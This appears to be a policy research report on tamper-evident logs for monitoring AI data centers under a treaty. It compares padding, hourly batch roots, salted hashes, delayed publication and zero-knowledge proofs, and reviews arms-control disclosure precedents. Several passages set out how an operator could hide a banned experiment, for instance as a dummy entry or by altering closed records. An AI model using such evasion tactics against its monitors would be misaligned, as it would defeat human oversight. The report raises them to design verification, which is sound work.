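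Nobody has built any of these constructions for a treaty. The designs come mainly from messaging apps and website certificates. The overheads below are calculated for the invented site, which logs 1,000 entries in an ordinary hour and 3,000 in each hour of its five-day surge.

### Checkpoints on a fixed schedule

The simplest measure is to have witnesses, rather than the operator, set the timing of checkpoints. Witnesses could request a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, and timestamp it using their own clocks. The operator then couldn't sign more often in busy weeks, or make a busy afternoon less obvious by delaying a checkpoint until after a quiet night. Outsiders could still check everything they could before, and would also notice a late checkpoint.

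*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a hardware device that applies a similar rule. The device hashes the traffic entering and leaving an AI data center, so that inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash. It holds traffic briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing carries little information. The inspecting side receives only hashes, which first pass through a timing stage that the monitored side controls, because that side has secrets to protect too. The device is only a design so far, and Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs testing.

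A fixed schedule hides when staff sign checkpoints, but not how much they log. A surge in logging would show just as clearly in the tree sizes, and a power failure would still cause a missing checkpoint.

### Padding every hour to the same size

If the treaty set a ceiling of 4,096 entries an hour and the operator filled every unused place with a dummy, an ordinary hour would contain 1,000 real entries and 3,096 dummies. The hashes of a day's 74,304 dummies would take up about 2.4 megabytes, at 32 bytes each. An hour of the surge would need only 1,096 dummies. In both cases the tree size would grow by 4,096. Outsiders could check consistency proofs and look for forks as on an unpadded log, but they could learn from the tree size only that the site normally logs no more than 4,096 entries an hour.

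Designers of messaging systems have used this method for years. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015), in *CONIKS*, describe a system that lets users of messaging apps check one another's encryption keys. A company can add any number of dummy users to its directory of keys, so outsiders learn only an upper limit on the number of real ones. The IETF's *Key Transparency* (2023), an early draft standard for such directories, applies the idea to how often the log changes. It states that no hash-based design of this kind can fully hide that rate, and suggests adding fake updates to keep the visible rate at a fixed maximum. The IETF's 2026 draft warns that fake entries may make up a substantial part of a log, and that even moderate use can make an append-only log unmanageable within several years.

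Proofs can reveal what the padding is meant to hide. Erbsen (2015), in the mailing-list post *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, pointed out that outsiders could estimate the number of users in a CONIKS directory by looking people up. The proof for each user shows how deep in the tree the nearest other entry branches off, and branches tend to lie deeper in a fuller tree. About 1,024 lookups would give the total to within roughly 4%. Erbsen recommended adding dummy entries and occasionally updating them so that real changes would not stand out.

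Perrin (2015), in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, a reply to Erbsen under the same title, thought a company could hide both the size and the growth of a CONIKS directory. The company would pad the directory to a large constant size, such as one billion users, reshuffle it every period and limit the number of lookups. Hiding size and growth would be harder in Erbsen's design, because outside verifiers would follow every entry from one period to the next. The company would have to simulate dummy users who joined, changed keys and left. An activity log avoids this difficulty because its entries never change, so dummy entries require no simulated behavior.

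An entry's position can still reveal how many entries are real. If the operator wrote the real entries first and the dummies last, a customer whose receipt showed place 2,900 in its hour would know that at least 2,900 entries were real. The operator should therefore shuffle each hour's entries and dummies together before building the tree. Melara and colleagues consider reordering the CONIKS directory for a similar reason, since one user's proofs can reveal changes to a neighboring entry. Reordering CONIKS means rebuilding a tree of perhaps millions of users, but shuffling 4,096 entries once an hour would take almost no time. Inspectors would then have to rely on the start times inside the entries to learn the order of events.

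The ceiling causes problems when real activity exceeds it. If the site produced 5,000 entries an hour for five days, raising the ceiling would reveal that the site was unusually busy. If the operator queued the extra entries instead, 108,480 would be waiting at the end of the fifth day, and the newest would wait more than a day to enter the log. The operator could alter entries in the queue without leaving a trace. Merging several jobs into one entry would keep the count down but make the entries harder to inspect.

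A better solution would be to reserve one of the 4,096 places for the root of an overflow tree. In most hours that place would hold a dummy, and in a very busy hour it would hold a root covering all the extra entries. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) uses this method for website certificates that last only a day or so. Nearly 100 of these would replace each ordinary certificate, so the paper puts each family of short-lived certificates into a hash tree and logs only the root. Under a treaty, the main leak would be through receipts, because an inclusion proof for an overflow entry would be longer than usual, and a customer who received one could tell that the site had passed its ceiling.

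Setting the ceiling too high would add little data. Even a limit of 16,384 entries an hour, more than five times the rate during the surge, would require about 369,000 dummies on an ordinary day, or 12 megabytes of hashes.

### Why random dummies do not hide the surge

An operator might prefer to add a random number of dummies each hour, so that the log has no ceiling to exceed. Suppose the number averages 3,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The surge adds 2,000 entries in a single hour, which is only two standard deviations, so an analyst might dismiss it as chance.

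But averaging over more hours reduces the noise without shrinking the surge. Over 24 hours, the standard deviation of the hourly average falls to about 204 (1,000 / √24), so by the end of its first day the surge is almost ten standard deviations above normal. Over the full 120 hours, the standard deviation falls to about 91, and the surge is 22 times as large.

The noise would need a standard deviation of about 22,000 entries an hour to make a five-day surge of this size look like an ordinary fluctuation. An operator can't add a negative number of dummy entries, so the average number added would probably have to be in the tens of thousands an hour too. If the operator kept the same random number for a whole month, analysts couldn't average it away, but they would immediately see a mid-month surge as a jump.

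Random dummies hide small changes for a while. If their standard deviation is 1,000, a lasting 10% rise in real activity would take more than five weeks to reach three standard deviations. But dummies that average 3,000 an hour add about as much overhead as padding to 4,096, which hides the surge completely.

### One batch root an hour

The operator could put each hour's entries into a separate small tree and publish only the tree's root, instead of padding one long log. These roots become the items of an outer log, and the public checkpoints cover only that outer log.

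```
outer log (public):       B1 ------ B2 ------ B3 ------ ...
                          |         |         |
hourly batch (closed):  1,000     1,000     3,000   entries
```

The public tree size now counts hours and reaches 8,760 after a year, regardless of the site's activity. If the operator later changes an entry, the root of that hour's batch changes, and the outer log no longer extends the checkpoints that outsiders saved. Outsiders can detect this with an ordinary consistency proof. Outside witnesses can also countersign the outer log without learning how many entries the batches contain.

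*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2025) uses a similar structure for messaging keys. Each item in its outer log contains a timestamp and the root of an inner tree. The paper treats a disagreement about when the operator created part of the log as equivalent to a fork, because users rely on those times to decide what to check. A treaty log should likewise record which hour each batch covers, so that the operator cannot stretch a batch over several hours. In the paper's design, the outer log gains an item whenever the operator adds a new set of keys, so the number of items can still rise with activity. A treaty would have to require exactly one item an hour, including hours when nothing happened.

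An inclusion proof now has two parts. The first shows that a batch is in the outer log. After a year the log holds 8,760 batches, so this part takes up to 14 hashes, because 2 to the 14th power is the first power of two above 8,760. The second part shows that an entry is in the batch, and its length depends on the batch's size. It takes at most 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and at most 12 for 3,000, so a customer could learn something about how busy the site was by counting the hashes in a receipt. Giving every batch 4,096 places and filling the empty ones with dummies makes the second part exactly 12 hashes long. The whole proof then has at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

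A padded log has the same shape. Since 4,096 is a power of two, each hour's entries fill one complete branch of the padded tree, and the root of that branch is in effect the batch root. After a year, a proof in the padded log also takes at most 26 hashes. But outsiders who see only batch roots cannot tell a full batch from an almost empty one, so if the treaty gave inclusion proofs to the states parties alone, the operator could leave out the dummy entries.

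After an outage, the operator should have to publish a separate batch of normal size, marked as late, for each missed hour. A single large batch might let outsiders estimate the backlog from the size of the proofs or the time taken to produce them. Cloudflare, which audits logs for other companies, reports that when one log failed to publish new checkpoints, a backlog of updates built up and proofs grew to six times their usual size.

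Hourly batches also give the operator up to an hour to change an entry before the root fixes it, as hourly checkpoints do. A batch every minute would shorten this to 60 seconds. If each batch had 128 places, proofs after a year would need 27 hashes instead of 26, but a researcher who started 500 experiments with one command would overflow the batch.

### Could a dummy hide a violation?

Dummy entries must look real to outsiders but be identifiable to inspectors. In the IETF's 2023 draft for key directories, the operator labels every update it sends to an outside auditor as real or fake, but under the 2026 draft, auditors cannot tell which is which.

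The messaging app Signal introduced a similar system in August 2026. Outside auditors check that the log has only grown and sign each state of it once, without seeing readable user data (Yen 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). This is enough for Signal because each user's app checks that user's own entry. Few people outside a data center could do the same for a treaty log, so the inspectors would need to know which entries were dummies.

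Labels alone would leave a loophole. In the 2023 draft, a fake update consists of random values that nobody will ever ask the operator to explain. Under a treaty with the same rule, an operator could log the hash of a banned experiment and tell the inspectors that it was a fake update. If a whistleblower later exposed the experiment, the operator could produce the matching record and claim that it had logged the work but mislabeled it by mistake.

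The treaty could close this loophole by making the operator account for every dummy. Each hour, the operator would choose a secret random number, called a seed, and make each dummy by hashing the word "dummy", the seed and the number of the dummy's place. Inspectors who received the seed could recreate all the dummies. Any other hash would have to be a real entry, and the operator would have to show them the record behind it. The operator could not explain the same hash as both a dummy and a real entry, because that would require two inputs with the same hash.

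Checking a day's 74,304 dummies this way would take a laptop less than a second. The operator could store a seed for each hour instead of the dummies, and a leaked seed would expose only that hour. This scheme is an inference from how hash functions work, and nobody has tried it under a treaty.

Checking a random sample of the dummies would be less reliable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of records. But if an operator disguised a single banned experiment as one of a day's 74,304 dummies, 3,200 checks would have only about a 4% chance of finding it.

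Sampling also reveals the tempo to the inspectors. If they sampled 3,200 places from an ordinary day and found that 24% held real entries, they could estimate the site's rate at about 1,000 entries an hour, with a standard error of about 31. A state that wanted to hide its tempo from the inspectors as well would need a different method.

An operator could still leave the experiment out of the log and put a properly made dummy in its place. An operator without dummies could leave it out too, but padding removes one clue, the number of entries. Eskandarian and colleagues encountered this problem when trying to hide the names of companies' internal websites in public certificate logs. They replace the private part of each name with a commitment, a sealed value that its owner can open later but cannot change. For secret.example.com, the log would show example.com and a commitment to "secret".

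A monitor working for the company can then no longer spot a false certificate by its name, but it can still count the certificates in the log. If the company ordered 40 and the log shows 41, something is wrong. As Eskandarian and colleagues note, the monitor has to know how many to expect. Padding the log with dummy certificates would defeat this check.

A treaty could hide the number of workloads in a site's log from the public with little loss of detection, because outsiders would rarely know how many the site should have recorded. Inspectors might well know, for example from power meters or counters in the chips, so hiding the number from them would weaken detection much more.

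### Publishing only a hash of each checkpoint

Under another arrangement, the operator would send the states parties the full checkpoint and a random value, called a salt. It would hash the two together and publish only the signed hash. Any state party could then confirm that its checkpoint matched the public hash without asking the others. A year of hashes would take up about 280 kilobytes, plus the signatures.

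The salt matters most when the log gains no entries. If it gained none between 9 and 10 a.m., its size and root would stay the same, so an unsalted hash of the checkpoint could repeat and show everyone that the site had been idle.

Outsiders could still catch an operator that signed two different hashes for the same hour, but they couldn't check that the log only grows. If the operator replaced the entire log between 9 and 10 a.m., the new hash would look as random as the old one. The states could detect the change, but outsiders wouldn't learn of it if the states had agreed to it. Outsiders could check the old hashes only if a later government or a whistleblower released the original checkpoints and salts, which anyone could then compare with what the operator had published.

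CONIKS does slightly better by linking its signed roots into a chain. Each root includes the hash of the previous one and its own period number, but no tree size. With hourly roots, an auditor needs about 2.5 kilobytes of data a day to follow one company's chain. A treaty could fix the order of its checkpoints by chaining its salted hashes in the same way. But the chain cannot show whether entries have disappeared from the tree beneath it, so CONIKS users check their own entries every period.

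Batch roots provide this missing check while hiding the size. They need more storage because outsiders must also keep consistency proofs, but the total would be only tens of megabytes a year per site.

### Publishing late

The operator could instead publish complete checkpoints, including tree sizes, after a delay. Outsiders could eventually check everything, but with a one-year delay they would not find a fork made in March until the following March.

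Signal allows far less time. According to Trail of Bits (2026), one of Signal's auditors, the app requires all three auditors to have endorsed the log's history within the past seven days. A completely malicious server could therefore show different users different logs for at most a week before the app warned them.

Delaying publication protects a secret only if it no longer needs protecting when the delay ends. A six-month delay would not have protected Discovery's Samsung app, which a certificate revealed eight months early. A year might be long enough for most product launches, but a state might want the figures from its military sites kept secret for much longer.

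If the operator published nothing during the delay, it could also alter the record, at least where the states parties did not object. Publishing a salted hash immediately and the checkpoint a year later would prevent this, since the checkpoint would have to match the hash. The treaty could also have the operator publish batch roots immediately and the true entry counts a year later. Outsiders could then detect a fork within hours of comparing checkpoints, while the research tempo would stay hidden for the year.

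### Proving growth without showing the size

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to show that its log had only grown since the last checkpoint. It would publish commitments that hide the tree size and the root, along with a proof that the new log contained everything in the old one.

Researchers have designed proofs of this kind for other records. In *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026), a provider proves at the end of each period that its table of users' keys has only gained entries, and random masking hides the contents. *TAP* (Reijsbergen, Maw and colleagues, 2022) describes a database for uses such as electricity billing. Auditors see only commitments and proofs, but they can confirm that the operator has deleted nothing and has sorted the data correctly.

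The computation required is now modest. *Guppy* (2026), a system that lets small devices verify updates to a blockchain, uses recursive proofs. Each new proof also verifies the previous one, so an outsider needs only the latest proof to check the whole history. With room for about a billion identifiers and 800 updates in each proof, the system handled about 289 updates a second, and each proof took up 141 kilobytes. At that rate, an hour of 4,096 entries would take about 14 seconds. A treaty log would need a somewhat different proof, which would probably be slower if the log used an ordinary hash function, because these proof systems work best with hash functions designed for them.

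Much smaller proofs are possible, but they need more preparation. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) gives a proof size of 256 bytes for Groth16, a widely used method. Groth16 requires a trusted setup for each type of statement, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs. Rival states would have to run the setup together, using a procedure that is secure as long as one participant is honest. Memory can also be a constraint. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) notes that many systems in use need memory proportional to the length of the computation they prove.

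Even perfect proofs could leak the tempo through their size or number. If each proof covers up to 800 entries, the invented site would publish two per hour ordinarily and four per hour during the surge. To prevent this, the operator would have to publish one proof of constant size every hour, with enough room for the busiest hour. That brings back the ceiling and its problems, although the empty places would be in the proof instead of the log.

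Outsiders who only want to check the log's growth gain little from these proofs beyond what batch roots already provide with ordinary hashes. The proofs could be worth using for statements about the entries themselves. Reijsbergen and colleagues' system can prove sums and averages of hidden values. An operator might similarly prove that the chip-hours it had logged for restricted research stayed below a monthly limit, without disclosing the total, though this would not show that the entries were accurate.

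Another possible use is to report a missing entry without revealing which one it is. Eskandarian and colleagues designed a proof of this kind for certificate logs, which shows that a log left out a certificate it had promised to include. The proof was 333 kilobytes and took about five seconds to make and a little over two to check. A company renting chips at a monitored site could in principle use the same method to expose an omission without identifying its job. The company would need a signed promise from the operator, and every log entry would need extra signatures. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the missing item may also make the omission harder to investigate.

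### The constructions compared

The table compares the seven constructions at the invented site, assuming hourly publication. All seven would reveal an outage longer than an hour, though the delayed arrangement would reveal it only a year later.

| Construction | What the operator publishes | What outsiders can check | What still leaks | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed schedule only | A full checkpoint every hour | Forks and growth | The number of new entries each hour | Almost nothing |
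| Padding to 4,096 an hour | A full checkpoint that always shows 4,096 new entries | Forks and growth | The ceiling, and any change to it | 74,304 dummies on an ordinary day, about 2.4 MB of hashes |
| Random dummies, standard deviation 1,000 | A full checkpoint with a noisy tree size | Forks and growth | Any large or lasting change, including the surge | About 72,000 dummies a day if they average 3,000 an hour |
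| Hourly batch roots | A checkpoint of the outer log, which gains one item an hour | Forks and any replaced or missing hour | Batch size, if inclusion proofs vary in length | 8,760 items a year and up to 26 hashes per inclusion proof |
| Salted hash of each checkpoint | One signed hash an hour | Two different hashes for the same hour, but not growth | Almost nothing | About 280 KB a year, and no public check for deleted entries |
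| One-year delay | Full checkpoints a year late | Forks and growth, a year late | Hourly tempo, a year late | A year in which outsiders can detect nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of growth | A hidden checkpoint and a proof every hour | Forks and growth | The number and size of proofs, unless the treaty fixes both | Perhaps 14 seconds of computing and 150 KB an hour, and much more complex software |

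## How have earlier treaties divided public from restricted data?

Earlier treaties have mostly given detailed data to governments and a few totals to the public. They have protected information about movement and timing more closely than information about quantity. None used signed logs, so applying them to checkpoints takes some inference. The closest precedents are START I and New START, under which Washington and Moscow limited and counted their long-range nuclear weapons.

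### START I sorted its data into three groups

Under START I, signed in July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union listed their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases in a shared database and agreed to notify each other of changes. Article VIII, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, let either side publish all the initial data, which described both arsenals as of September 1, 1990. Geographic coordinates and site diagrams could be released only if both sides agreed. The two governments left the release of most later data to further talks.

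Those talks produced an annex in May 1994. As revised in the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), it covers 153 types of notification and has a rule for each.

| Rule | Types of notification | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never public | 24 | Missile flight tests, accidental loss of a weapon, serial numbers of mobile missiles |
| Public three months after the activity ends | 100 | Half-yearly updates of the database, new bases, destroyed silos, inspections |
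| Public after three months unless the side that supplied the information objects | 29 | Movements of mobile launchers, large bomber exercises, emergency dispersal of forces |

An objection could last "until further notice". Neither side could publish coordinates or the names of inspectors, whatever the group. A separate annex, the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, covered the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Only the side that supplied the recordings could publish them, unless both agreed otherwise.

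The annexes give no reasons for these rules, but some are easy to guess. A mobile launcher survives an attack by being hard to find, and a sudden series of departures could mean that a country was preparing for war. Information about a destroyed silo is much less useful to an enemy.

*New START Data Exchange*, by Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the United States and Russia published totals twice a year from 1994 to 2009. The United States would also send the unclassified version of the database, with details of each type of weapon and each base, to anyone who asked. Officials told Kristensen that they released it only on request because Russia objected to publishing it.

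### New START closed most of it

New START took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The governments exchanged more than before, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile and an identifying code for each weapon. Article VII set the rules for publication:

- Each side may publish data about its own forces.
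- Publishing the other side's data requires agreement in a joint commission.
- Coordinates, identifying codes and site diagrams stay closed unless the commission agrees otherwise.
- Either side may publish the totals for both.

The treaty therefore allowed the United States to publish nearly everything it sent to Russia about its own arsenal, but it did not require either government to publish anything. After the first exchange in March 2011, a US official told Kristensen, "All exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release." The official said that some very general numbers might follow in six months or more, if at all.

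Independent analysts were angry. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, asked how this could be called transparent when START I had given the public totals twice a year. Critics also pointed out that the government had just sent Moscow the figures it was hiding from its own citizens. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* quotes Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators, as saying that American deployments had for years been "laid bare to the other side".

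Defenders of the secrecy replied in online debates that the treaty's transparency was meant for the two governments. They argued that each side became safer by knowing what the other had, but that letting a few enthusiasts read missile specifications made nobody safer. They added that voters elect representatives to look at such things for them. The critics answered that the same reasoning would let a government hide its budget, which few people read either, and that officials behave better when outsiders can check on them.

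Kristensen also argued that nuclear states outside the treaty would be less willing to join future negotiations, as Washington hoped they would, if they knew less about the two largest arsenals. The same argument applies to AI logs, because a government deciding whether to accept monitoring might want to see how existing members' logs had worked in practice.

### What six numbers could not explain

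The first New START data release, in mid-2011, gave three totals for each country. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, called it "slim picking" and compared it with his own estimates. His estimate of deployed warheads was off by four for the US and by 122, or about 8%, for Russia. He had also estimated that Russia had 534 deployed missiles and bombers, while the official figure was 521.

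Outsiders could thus make close estimates without the restricted data. Some of that accuracy probably came from the detailed START I tables, the last of which was less than two years old, and the estimates would probably get worse as those tables aged.

The next release showed the limits of publishing only totals. In *New START Data*, Kristensen reported that Russia had gained 29 deployed warheads while losing five missiles and bombers, leaving it 16 warheads above the treaty's ceiling. This was not a violation, because the ceiling did not bind until 2018. Under START I, analysts could have looked up which type of missile had changed. From the totals, Kristensen could only list possible explanations, such as new missiles with three warheads each, old single-warhead missiles going out of service, and submarines entering or leaving repair.

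The American figures could mislead in a different way. The number of deployed missiles and bombers fell by 60, from 882 to 822, but Kristensen thought that most of the drop came from removing leftover equipment from bombers that no longer had a nuclear mission. The treaty had counted these "phantom" bombers because of the equipment, so the total fell while the usable force stayed the same. A software update at a data center could distort tree sizes in the same way.

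The two governments probably learned nothing new from the totals, since each already had the full exchange. Outsiders could use the totals to compare both arsenals with the ceiling, as Kristensen did in 2011, but they had to trust the figures because they couldn't check them against the restricted database. If the two governments had published a hash of each exchange, historians could one day use it to check whether a declassified copy matched the original.

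### The exchange stops

The arrangement lasted through the first months of the war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* reported, with some surprise, that the two sides still exchanged their data and the State Department still published the totals even after Russia had put nuclear forces on high alert.

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States withheld its March update in return. But in May the United States published its totals, so Russia got them from the same announcement as the public. According to The Moscow Times' *Pressing Russia, U.S. Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty* (2023), the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers as of March 1. The State Department's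 statement, quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 20*, called the release voluntary and confirmed that Russia had not received the March update.

Teasdale (2023), in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*, argued that publication kept Russia from portraying the United States as equally responsible for the breakdown. On this view, the release was aimed partly at countries outside the treaty. It did not persuade Russia to publish its own totals, which the State Department's table listed as "Not provided".

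Without the exchange, US intelligence could still use satellites and other national means of surveillance to assess whether Russia was within the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a State Department report, based on such surveillance, that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024. Outsiders had only this tentative assessment for 2024, whereas in 2011 anyone could have found an excess of 16 warheads from a public table.

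New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

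Each stage of this decline reduced what the public could learn, and outsiders had no say. Governments had the right to publish, but this did not help outsiders once a government chose not to. For a treaty on AI logs, whether governments are required to publish or only allowed to could matter more than which data the treaty lists as open.

### A monitoring network that went quiet

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, would ban all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a network of more than 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty requires the organization to protect confidential information about civil and military activities, and requires states to give special handling to data they receive in confidence. It also lets states shield sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear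 testing.

Governments get the best access. Through the CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*, users nominated by member states can see the stations' data, the analyses made from them, and figures on the network's performance. Scientists can apply for data too, but the CTBTO considers only research projects, limits the data to a particular period and region, and makes every participant sign a confidentiality contract. Under a policy in a CTBTO document (2022), each contractor sees only what its task requires and loses access when the contract ends.

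An accident in Russia showed how this division worked in practice. On August 8, 2019, an explosion during a rocket test at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear engineers and caused a radiation spike nearby. Two days later, the CTBTO said that four of its stations had detected an event coinciding with the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019).

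The same day, the two Russian monitoring stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13. According to The Fiji Times, Russian officials told the CTBTO that they were having "communication and network issues".

The public heard about this only because the head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, chose to mention it. A University of Vienna page that followed the accident (2019) records his Twitter message of August 18, eight days after the first two stations stopped sending data. Governments with access to the network's performance figures could presumably have noticed much earlier.

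Once outsiders knew which stations were silent, they could compare the outages with the likely path of any radioactive plume. Zerbo had also posted a simulation of where the wind would have carried one. The simulated plume reached Dubna on August 10, Kirov on August 11 and Zalesovo on August 13, close to the times when those stations stopped. Bilibino, in the far east of Siberia, lay outside the simulated area. Michael Schöppner, a Vienna scientist, told DW that Russia had seven such radiation stations and that the loss of four or five could indicate that somebody had switched them off deliberately, because they were the ones in the path of the air.

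*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, considered whether the outages could be a coincidence and called the Russian explanation vague. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, if each of seven stations were down on 1% of days, independently of the rest, four or more would be down on the same day about once in three million days. That makes coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fault in a shared communications link, which could cut off several stations at once and is more or less what Russia claimed.

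Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, said in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. The missing data had also become evidence in itself. On August 20, two days after Zerbo's message, the CTBTO said that at least one station was transmitting again, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). Publicity may have sped up the repair, but the timing alone can't show that.

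So governments could probably already have seen everything that publicity exposed. But publicity brought in outside scientists and forced Russia to give its explanation publicly. If public checkpoints had been due every hour, outsiders would have noticed a missing one the same day, without depending on an official to tell them.

### Inspectors' reports and an unnamed stockpile

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps inspection information confidential by default. Its 1972 model safeguards agreement, the basis for most nuclear inspections, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may share what it learns from inspections only with staff who need it and with its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

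This rule was hard to enforce for the agency's reports on Iran. They went to governments as restricted documents, but for years news agencies and research institutes obtained copies within hours or days. The board often approved official release later. The leaks gave governments no new information, but they let outside experts check politicians' accounts against the figures for enriched uranium. Iran complained repeatedly about them. If a treaty restricts checkpoints to 20 governments, its drafters should expect some checkpoints to leak as well, probably when a leak suits one of those governments. Such leaks would be a poor basis for continuous monitoring.

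The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. A state can mark the information it supplies as confidential, and inspectors must keep the most sensitive material under tight control. Other member states still routinely receive that state's declarations of weapons and chemical plants. The public gets only general information that the members have agreed to release, unless the state concerned consents to releasing more.

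One country used these rules to keep its name out of the treaty organization's public reports, which for years described the destruction of a stockpile belonging to "A State Party". The other members knew all along which country it was, and researchers and journalists widely identified it as South Korea. Outsiders could identify a data center behind a code name in the same way.

### A log that publishes three years late

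The European Union publishes parts of its carbon market's transaction log after a delay. Companies in this market must hand in an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell these allowances. The EU Transaction Log records and checks every transfer. The public can see each plant's verified emissions every year, but the EU's 2019 registry rules delay the publication of individual transfers, including the names of both parties, by three years. An older version of the rules set the delay at five years.

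The delay is meant to stop competitors from watching transfers as they happen, which might let them infer a company's trading strategy or planned output. Regulators see the records at once, so the delay does not weaken their checks. Economists have used the old data to study who trades with whom, but the public cannot spot a suspicious pattern until three years after the transfers.

This log resembles an AI activity log more closely than a warhead count does, because each entry records an event and its time. It separates the yearly figure that shows whether a plant has met its obligations from the individual transfers that reveal its business. But outsiders trust the European Commission to keep the log honestly and don't receive checkpoints that would let them verify it, so it isn't a precedent for public tamper detection.

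### Slow totals and hourly counts

Warhead totals are a weak precedent for tree sizes because nuclear arsenals change slowly. Russia's deployed warheads rose by 29, or less than 2%, over about seven months in 2011. The hypothetical AI site from earlier sections tripled its rate of new entries within an hour. New START's public tables listed three numbers per country twice a year, while one site with hourly checkpoints would publish 8,760 tree sizes a year.

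If the site copied New START, it would publish only a half-yearly total. That total would normally be about 4.4 million entries, and the five-day surge would add 240,000, or about 5%. Outsiders might notice that the total was slightly high, but they could not tell whether the extra work came in one burst or was spread over the six months. A state that accepted such totals for its missiles would therefore have made little concession toward showing its activity by the hour.

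Readers could also compare the totals with a treaty limit. New START capped deployed warheads at 1,550, so they could see at once that a published figure of 1,566 was above the cap. A tree size of 1,360,000 would not show whether anyone had complied with an AI treaty unless that treaty capped the number of log entries.

Research tempo is more like the launcher movements and exercises in START I, since both show when an organization is busy and perhaps what it is preparing to do. The two governments told each other about those events, kept them from the public for at least three months, and let the owner block their release after that. A government could cite that rule to keep hourly tree sizes from the public, but would find it harder to cite against publishing hourly batch roots, which hide the tempo.

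## Which arrangement holds up when each is tested?

Publishing the hourly batch roots and giving the entry counts only to the states parties holds up best across the five cases below. This exposes tampering about as well as full publication does, without showing the public when a site is busy. The comparison is based on reasoning about how hash trees would work at the invented site that normally logs 1,000 entries an hour. Real governments would no doubt think of tactics it leaves out.

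The five arrangements are:

- Full publication: everyone gets each hour's checkpoint and the consistency proofs.
- Batch roots: everyone gets the checkpoints of an outer log that gains one root an hour, and only the parties learn how many entries each root covers.
- Salted hash: everyone gets one hash an hour, and only the parties get the checkpoint and the random salt behind it.
- 90-day delay: the parties get full checkpoints at once, and everyone else gets them 90 days later.
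- Parties only: outsiders get nothing.

We assume that every recipient's computer checks each new item against everything else it holds. We also assume that no witnesses countersign, because they would stop some of the cheating before anyone could compare the arrangements.

### Five cases

Suppose the operator shows one treaty member a false branch of the log. Under the first three arrangements, that state can find the conflict within the hour by checking what it received against the public copy. Under the last two, it has to ask another member. If it never asks, it can still find the conflict after 90 days when the delayed copy is published, but it has no way to find it under parties-only access.

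Batch roots give the clearest evidence of this fork. With ordinary checkpoints, if the branches have different lengths, the victim can show only a failed consistency proof. With batch roots, the size of the outer log is the number of hours since it began, so both branches have the same size at 10 a.m., and the two different signed roots are enough to prove the fork. A salted hash works nearly as well if the operator also signs the hour and the salt. Otherwise the operator could claim that the state had used the wrong hour or salt.

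The collusion test uses a treaty with only two members, because in a treaty of 20 the other 18 would hold old checkpoints. The host logs a banned experiment on March 1, and on April 30 the two governments agree to remove it. If the operator then publishes roots for the altered log, outsiders who hold full checkpoints or batch roots will see a consistency proof fail within the hour.

A careful operator that was tampering with the log would leave the published roots alone and alter only the closed records. It could continue for years, since adding to a hash tree requires only the old hashes, not the old entries. Outsiders would notice nothing, but the altered records would no longer match the roots, and the next government, court or new member to check them would discover the change.

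With salted hashes, the operator can switch to the altered log on April 30, and every later hash will match it. Only the March and April hashes would reveal the switch, and only if somebody thought to ask the operator to open them. The 90-day delay fails completely because the March 1 checkpoint isn't due until May 30, so the operator can publish a false series from the start. Parties-only access fails too, and no arrangement helps if the governments agree before March 1 to leave the experiment out.

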